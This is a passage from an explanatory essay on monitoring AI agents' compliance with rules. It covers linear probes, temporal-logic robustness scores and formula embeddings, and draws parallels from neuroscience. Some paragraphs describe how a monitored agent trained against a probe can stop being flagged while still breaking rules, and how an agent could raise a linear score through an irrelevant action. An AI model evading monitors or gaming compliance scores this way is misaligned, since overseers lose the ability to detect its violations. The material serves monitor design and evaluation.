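Adding 32 times this vector to the requested object's patches raised the success rate of one model, OpenWAM, from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. So the instruction signal can guide the action, but the prior normally outweighs it. The result is stronger evidence that the signal can affect the action than of how much it did so before the intervention, because such a large change may push activations outside their range in training.

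The refund agent could have a similar problem. Suppose it learned from thousands of exports without notices, and the shop then adds the notice rule to its instructions. A linear probe might perfectly identify the new rule from the agent's activations while the old habit still determines what the agent does. The probe would then be useless for predicting violations.

### Is reliable correlation enough for a monitor?

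A developer can argue that it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe computed the verdict if the goal is only to catch violations. A probe whose score reliably goes with rule-breaking can be used to stop the agent at the right moments either way. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose which model should handle each problem, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. That saving didn't depend on whether the models themselves used the signal the probes detected.

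This answer works as long as the traces in use resemble the test traces. Even a change of settings can weaken the correlation. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its success rate in mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so much of the signal remained in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read. A shop that increases its agent's reasoning effort would need to retest its monitor.

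The answer also fails in the case that worried Marks, when two things that always occurred together in training no longer do. In the robots' ordinary scenes, the requested object is nearly always the one the robot picks up, so a probe trained on those scenes may read either the requested object or the robot's choice. If it learned to read the requested object, it would be wrong about the robot's choice in most of Jiang and colleagues' altered scenes, which are the cases where a monitor is needed.

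A probe that merely correlates with violations is least reliable when someone optimises against it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 traces, and a probe flags 90 of them because they share an unusual style of reasoning. If the developer trains the agent to avoid flags, it may lose that style and still break the rule in 100 traces, none of which the probe flags.

Training on a probe's signal doesn't always have this result. Ji and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded OpenWAM for making the requested object linearly readable in the image patches. Its success rate on a benchmark of altered instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, even though they removed the linear readout before testing. The stronger signal changed the behaviour because the model's later layers used it. A developer therefore needs evidence that the agent uses what the probe reads before training on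 a compliance probe, but not before using one only for monitoring.

In either case, people should review a random sample of the traces that the monitor does not flag. In the example with 100 violations, 10 of the 910 unflagged traces (about 1%) broke the rule before training. After training, 100 of 1,000 (10%) would break it, and a sample of a few hundred would be enough to reveal the change.

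## What is lost when compliance becomes one linear score

Someone reviewing a flagged trace wants to know which rule the agent broke, how serious the breach was and how to fix it. A linear score rarely provides this information, even if the monitor classifies every trace correctly, because it gives the same number to every trace on a plane parallel to the boundary.

### Which rule was broken, and when

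The exact violation count for the two refund rules, e − en + l − la, equals 1 both for an export without a notice and for a large refund without an approval. Someone should write to the customer in the first case and find a manager in the second.

Other weights can distinguish the two cases. The score (e − en) + 2(l − la) is 1 if the agent broke only the notice rule, 2 if it broke only the approval rule and 3 if it broke both. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of broken rules gets its own score, but this requires very accurate features. If ten rule indicators have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the weighted score has a standard deviation of about 30, while neighbouring scores differ by 1. A separate threshold for each rule would identify which rules were broken without this problem.

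The final score also doesn't show when the agent broke a rule. An agent that pays without approval on its second call and one that does so on its two-hundredth both finish in the "broken" state. A monitor that computes the score after every call can recover the time, because the agent breaks the rule that approval comes before payment at the first call that takes the score across the threshold. This works less well for the rule that every export has a notice at the same step or later. The score crosses the threshold at each export and returns when the notice goes out. If the notice never goes out, no particular call marks the breach, so the monitor can at best report the export that had no notice.

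For a limit on a quantity, robustness is the lowest value of the limit minus the quantity during the time window. If refunds peak at £120 over a £500 limit, robustness is −120 whether the breach happens in the first hour or the ninth, and whether it lasts a minute or all day. Storing the time of the lowest value as well would show when the breach was at its worst, but not how long it lasted.

### How badly

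Suppose the shop sets three limits: refunds to one customer total at most £500, a manager approves within 24 hours, and the customer gets a notice within 72 hours. To compare pounds with hours, we express the agent's margin under each limit as a fraction of that limit. These fractions are in brackets below, with negative numbers for breaches.

| Agent | Refunds | Approval | Notice | Sum | Minimum |
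| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £100 (0.80) | 6 hours (0.75) | 90 hours (−0.25) | 1.30 | −0.25 |
| B | £450 (0.10) | 21 hours (0.125) | 63 hours (0.125) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| C | £625 (−0.25) | 30 hours (−0.25) | 90 hours (−0.25) | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Agent A sent its notice 18 hours late, while agent B obeyed every rule. A still has the higher sum because its small refunds and quick approval outweigh the late notice, so no threshold on the sum can accept B and reject A. Giving the notice ten times as much weight fixes this pair, but then an agent that refunds £100 and sends its notice at once could get its approval ten days late and still have a positive total.

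Taking the minimum of the three numbers, as robustness does for "and", classifies all three agents correctly. But it gives A and C the same score, although C broke three rules and A broke one. Adding only the shortfalls gives 0.25 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C. That score is not linear in the three numbers, because the system has to replace each surplus with 0 before adding. An agent that broke only the notice rule, by 54 hours, would also get the same 0.75 as C.

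All these scores depend on the scale. If we didn't divide by the limits, C's breaches would be −125 pounds, −6 hours and −18 hours, and the minimum would nearly always reflect the refunds. Someone has to decide how many hours of delay are as bad as a pound of overspending.

A probe trained on yes-or-no labels is even less likely to measure severity. A refund of £501 and one of £50,000 have the same label, so any difference between their scores depends on what else the probe picks up from the activations.

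### Honoured or never triggered

The score for the notice rule alone, n − e + 1/2, is the same whether the agent exported data and sent a notice or did neither. In the second case, the agent satisfied the rule *vacuously*, meaning that the condition that triggers the rule never occurred.

Suppose a rule requires an agent to send a notice whenever it exports data. The agent exports data in 20 of 1,000 traces and sends a notice in 10 of those 20. It complies with the rule in 99% of all traces, but in only half of the traces where the rule applies. If its operator then moves it to a job in which every task involves an export, it could break the rule in about half of its tasks, and a monitor that reported 99% compliance will have given no warning of this.

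For a single rule, a different linear score can tell the four cases apart. The score 2n − e is −1 if the agent broke the rule, 0 if nothing happened, 1 if the agent exported data and sent the notice, and 2 if it sent an unneeded notice. With two rules, different cases can again get the same score. If the monitor adds 2a − l for the approval rule, a total of 0 can mean that neither rule applied, or that the agent followed one and broke the other. It is simpler to report the two triggers, e and l, next to the verdict.

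### Repairing the trace

A linear score has the same weights for every trace, so a given change always moves the score by the same amount. Under the naive score n − e + a − l + 1/2, an agent that has exported data without a notice and paid a small refund without approval scores −1/2. Sending the notice would raise the score to 1/2, but so would getting approval for the refund, which doesn't need it. An agent trying to raise its score could get the approval and leave the customer uninformed.

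The exact violation count has a different problem, because the shortest way to its boundary can lead to a point that matches no possible trace. Its features are e, en, l and la, so the same trace is the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and the nearest boundary point is (0.875, 0.125, −0.125, 0.125). An agent can't make a negative or fractional number of large refunds. The count is still useful if the system tries real actions instead of following the score's direction. For example, sending the notice lowers the count from 1 to 0, while getting an approval leaves it at 1.

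Some breaches, such as an unapproved payment, cannot be repaired, but a late notice still satisfies the export rule if that rule has no deadline. The violation count is 1 in both cases. The automaton's states distinguish them, because a notice moves it from "notice owed" back to "nothing owed", while no event moves it out of "broken".

### What remains in the features

The shop could recover some of the lost information by storing the four atoms of each trace beside its score, which takes four bits per trace.

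| Question | Do the four atoms answer it? | What else the shop needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which rule did the agent break? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did the rule apply? | Yes | Nothing |
| When did the breach happen? | No | The order and times of the calls |
| How serious was it? | No | Amounts and delays |
| Can the agent still repair it? | Partly | Automaton states and the available actions |

The answers to the first two questions disappear only in the final sum, so they can be recovered from the features. Times and amounts disappear earlier, when someone turns the trace into atoms, so no monitor that receives only the atoms can recover them.

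Richer features move this limit without removing it. The classifier of Ferfoglia and colleagues keeps a list of numbers beside its verdict, one for each of a set of readable temporal formulas, so a user can see which formulas mattered. But it represents a trajectory τ by a function that compares τ with every other trajectory ξ:

2 · exp(−‖ξ − τ‖²/ε) − 1.

The constant ε sets how quickly the function falls as ξ moves away from τ. Two trajectories much closer together than √ε have almost identical functions, and therefore almost identical lists. If refunds peak at £499 in one trajectory and £501 in the other, a large ε can erase the only difference relevant to the rule.

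### How much of a temporal rule fits into a vector

Rules can also lose information when they become vectors. A company might want such vectors to search for similar policies, or to let a single model take any policy as input. The kernel of Bortolussi and colleagues already treats formulas as vectors, but each vector is an infinitely long list of robustness values.

Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues (2024), in *stl2vec*, compressed these lists. They computed the kernel for 1,000 random formulas, then used kernel principal component analysis to find the directions along which the formulas vary most. For formulas about three variables, such as the refund total, the waiting time and the number of exports, 10 directions captured 95% of the variation and 13 captured 98%. With ten variables, reaching those percentages took 24 and 35 directions.

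They could interpret 2n + 1 of the directions for formulas with n variables:

- The first direction follows the formula's median robustness, which shows how easy the formula is to satisfy. A formula that no trajectory can satisfy scored −0.064 and one that every trajectory satisfies scored 0.059, close to the two ends of the range. A strongly negative value could warn a shop that its policy is impossible to obey.
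- The next n directions, one per variable, measure similarity to formulas whose robustness varies a lot from one trajectory to another.
- The last n measure how much each variable matters, which the team tested by replacing that variable with a constant 0 and recording how far the robustness moved.

Saveri and colleagues write that these directions explain more than 95% of the variation when there are more than five variables. Their own count of directions implies a slightly lower share for six variables, because they interpret 13 directions but need 16 to explain 95% of the variation.

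The leftover variation affects predictions. The team used the vectors to predict robustness in a three-variable epidemic model, and accuracy kept improving until the vectors had about 300 coordinates. With 500, the median relative error on single trajectories was 2.5%, about the same as with the full kernel. Ten coordinates may therefore be enough to group similar policies but too few to replace a policy in a monitor.

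Formulas that differ only on a few complicated trajectories get almost the same vector, because the kernel gives such trajectories little weight. Suppose two refund policies agree except on one kind of fraud, which makes up one trajectory in 10,000. If each agreement counts as +1 and each disagreement as −1, the average is 0.9998. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a distribution in which this fraud is common, but only if they have anticipated it.

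### Recovering a rule from its vector

If the company could turn a vector back into a written rule, it could check what information the vector preserved. Saveri and Bortolussi (2023), in *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae*, tried this with formulas built from up to five yes-or-no variables and the words "and", "or" and "not", without temporal operators. Their neural network turned a formula's written structure into a vector, then tried to rebuild the formula from it. The rebuilt formula matched the original exactly 93.9% of the time. A version that also received a vector representing the formula's meaning, based on whether it was true or false for different inputs, succeeded 87.4% of the time.

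The network produced only similar formulas when given the meaning alone. Their meanings were an average distance of 6.3 from the intended one, compared with 18.7 between random formulas. Formulas it produced from the same meaning vector had an average similarity of 0.80, so they agreed on about 90% of inputs.

That is only limited reassurance, because two formulas over five variables that agree on 90% of the 32 combinations still disagree on about three. The best linear boundary on the raw refund atoms differs from the real policy on only one combination in sixteen, which gives a similarity of 0.875. The linear and non-linear rule sets therefore differ on a smaller share of combinations than two of the network's attempts typically do.

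A rule's exact wording cannot be recovered from its meaning alone, because equivalent formulas share one vector. For example, "if the agent exports data, it sends a notice" and "if the agent sends no notice, it exports no data" are satisfied by exactly the same traces. Losing the difference doesn't affect a monitor, but it could matter to someone who has to explain the rule to staff.

In *Bridging Logic and Learning*, Candussio, Saveri and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to recover temporal formulas from vectors, using 78,000 formula-vector pairs. Each vector held a formula's similarity to 1,024 fixed reference formulas. At the median, the best model's output disagreed with the original formula on 2.7% of trajectories, but for a quarter of the formulas it disagreed on more than 10.8%. At the 99th percentile it disagreed on 66%, which is worse than most randomly chosen formulas would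 do. The recovered formulas were often shorter than the originals, which makes them easier to read, but a shop would have to test whether the missing part was redundant or an exception it needed.

Many vectors don't correspond to any rule. When the team searched the space for a formula that separates normal from abnormal behaviour, the search sometimes proposed vectors far from any real formula, and the model tended to write something invalid from them. Similarly, the refund trace with minus an eighth of a large refund doesn't correspond to any possible behaviour.

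### A faster copy of the kernel

Computing the kernel takes a lot of memory because it requires evaluating every formula on thousands of trajectories. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to convert a formula's text directly into a vector, so that inner products between vectors match the kernel's similarities. For 2,000 formulas and 16,000 trajectories, this cut the time from 49 seconds to about 2 and the memory from 123 gigabytes to 1.5.

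The copy keeps the broad similarities between rules. Equivalent formulas had an average similarity of 0.966, compared with 0.997 under the kernel. Formulas with similar text but different meanings scored 0.308, compared with 0.225 under the kernel, so similar wording still raises the score slightly.

Quantitative information was preserved less well. The team trained a small neural network to predict two properties of a formula from either the new vectors or the kernel's similarities.

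| Property | Measure | New vectors | Kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average robustness | Correlation | 0.910 | 0.999 |
| Average robustness | Mean error | 0.399 | 0.064 |
| Probability that a trajectory complies | Correlation | 0.947 | 0.994 |
| Probability that a trajectory complies | Mean error | 0.062 | 0.023 |

The predicted probability of compliance was off by an average of 6.2 percentage points, even though its correlation with the true value was 0.947. A shop whose agents break a rule in 1% of traces couldn't use a prediction with that much error. Another transformer also recovered formulas less faithfully from the new vectors. Their robustness had a median cosine similarity of 0.869 to that of the originals, compared with 0.985 for the best model of 2025. That comparison is uneven because the new decoder had only a quarter of the training.

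One loss is the opposition between a rule and its negation. Under the plain kernel, the vectors of φ and "not φ" are exactly opposite, because negation reverses the sign of the robustness. The model is trained to copy a different version, which rescales each pair's similarity to a number c between −1 and 1 and then computes exp(−5(1 − c)). This gives 0.007 for an unrelated pair (c = 0) and 0.00005 for a rule and its negation (c = −1). Both targets are practically zero, so training pushes both pairs towards right angles. A linear score that is high for "always send a notice" therefore need not be low for its negation.

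### Squares and tetrahedra

Making more rules linear, whether by hand or through training, can also cause a representation to lose structure. Let a be +1 if the agent exported data and −1 if it didn't, and let b be +1 if there was a notice and −1 if there wasn't. The four points (a, b) are the corners of a square. Going from "no export" to "export" means moving two units to the right, with or without a notice. A probe for exports trained only on traces with notices therefore also works on traces without them.

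If a is 1 when there is an export and −1 when there is not, and b records notices the same way, the four possible cases are the corners of a square. No straight line separates the two cases that obey the rule "a notice exactly when there is an export" from the two that break it. A plane can separate them if the product is added as a third coordinate, h·ab, with h nonzero. When h = 1, the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any group of them from the rest.

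The third coordinate also makes the direction that represents an export depend on whether the trace has a notice. An export moves the point by (2, 0, 2h) in traces with a notice and by (2, 0, −2h) in traces without one. The cosine of the angle between these directions is (1 − h²)/(1 + h²). On the tetrahedron it is 0, so a probe trained on traces with notices does no better than guessing on traces without them. Marks worried about this case, in which a feature and its XOR with another feature are equally strong.

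The cost depends on h. The table assumes independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction.

| Shape | h | Cosine between export directions | Accuracy on "notice exactly when there is an export" | Accuracy of the export probe in the new condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 0 | 1 | 75% at best | over 99.9% |
| Distorted square | 0.5 | 0.6 | 95% | 99% |
| Tetrahedron | 1 | 0 | over 99.9% | 50% |

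A moderate distortion can give nearly all of both readability and transfer. The two conditional refund rules need the products en and la, which distort the space in the same way. A model that stores these products weakly could make the policy readable and still have an export probe that transfers, provided the noise is low enough for a probe to read the weak coordinate.

### The same trade-off in the brain

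Neuroscientists have measured both properties in monkeys. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, respond to mixtures of task features rather than to single features. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects, and asked how many different yes-or-no classifications a linear readout could make from the activity. Neurons that responded to varied non-linear mixtures of features allowed many more classifications than specialised neurons would. The readout could still identify each task feature after the team removed individual neurons' selectivity for it. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the number of possible classifications fell sharply.

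Transfer requires a different measurement. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed for all four images without warning. After experiencing the change with one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the change, so they seem to have inferred which of the two contexts they were in.

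Four images and two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. Bernardi and colleagues used these divisions for two measures:

- *Shattering dimensionality* is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all 35 divisions, with training examples from every condition.
- *Cross-condition generalisation performance* is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. If a decoder learns to read the context from rewarded trials only, for example, the team tests it on unrewarded ones.

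If the brain stored context, reward and action along three separate directions, the eight conditions would form the corners of a box. All three variables would transfer perfectly, but a plane could separate only 7 of the 35 divisions without error. If the brain instead placed the conditions at random in a space with many dimensions, a plane could separate all 35, but none would transfer.

The recordings fell between these extremes. Just before a new image appeared, shattering dimensionality was 0.70 in the hippocampus and about 0.75 in two prefrontal areas, significantly higher than a box with the same transfer would give. Context and reward on the previous trial transferred in all three areas. The previous action transferred in the prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although a decoder trained on all conditions could identify it from hippocampal activity.

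High accuracy on the conditions used in training did not guarantee transfer to new ones. Before the image appeared, decoders read the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, and with about 80% accuracy on conditions left out of training. After it appeared, decoding from the other prefrontal area was also about 90% accurate, but no better than chance on the left-out conditions. Transfer was also more closely related to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer accuracy fell significantly in all three areas, by 7 to 11 percentage points, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not change significantly. This correlation doesn't show that the monkeys erred because the geometry had changed.

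The team found an even sharper contrast in a small artificial network that learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, a linear decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four, with 96% average accuracy. Only the two splits that the network had learned to report transferred better than chance. If language models behave similarly, a probe can find a linear boundary for a rule set that played no part in the model's training, but the boundary is unlikely to hold under conditions the probe has not seen.

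The parallel directions are missing from the activations themselves, so storing the activations with the score does not recover the lost information. The developer needs labelled traces from every important condition, or another layer where the activations are better arranged.

The arrangement of activity can change between stages of processing. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. No linear boundary can give that verdict if the activity stores only the two numbers along separate directions, for the same reason that none can check whether a count equals a stated number. Activity in the prefrontal cortex first represented the numbers precisely, along with their order. It then moved to a stage with few dimensions, where the same decision direction worked for every number and the verdict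 carried over to new pairs. The verdict is therefore best read from the later activity, though the earlier activity better shows which numbers led to it. If a language model processed a refund policy this way, a monitor could take its score from a late layer and look for the broken rule in an earlier one.
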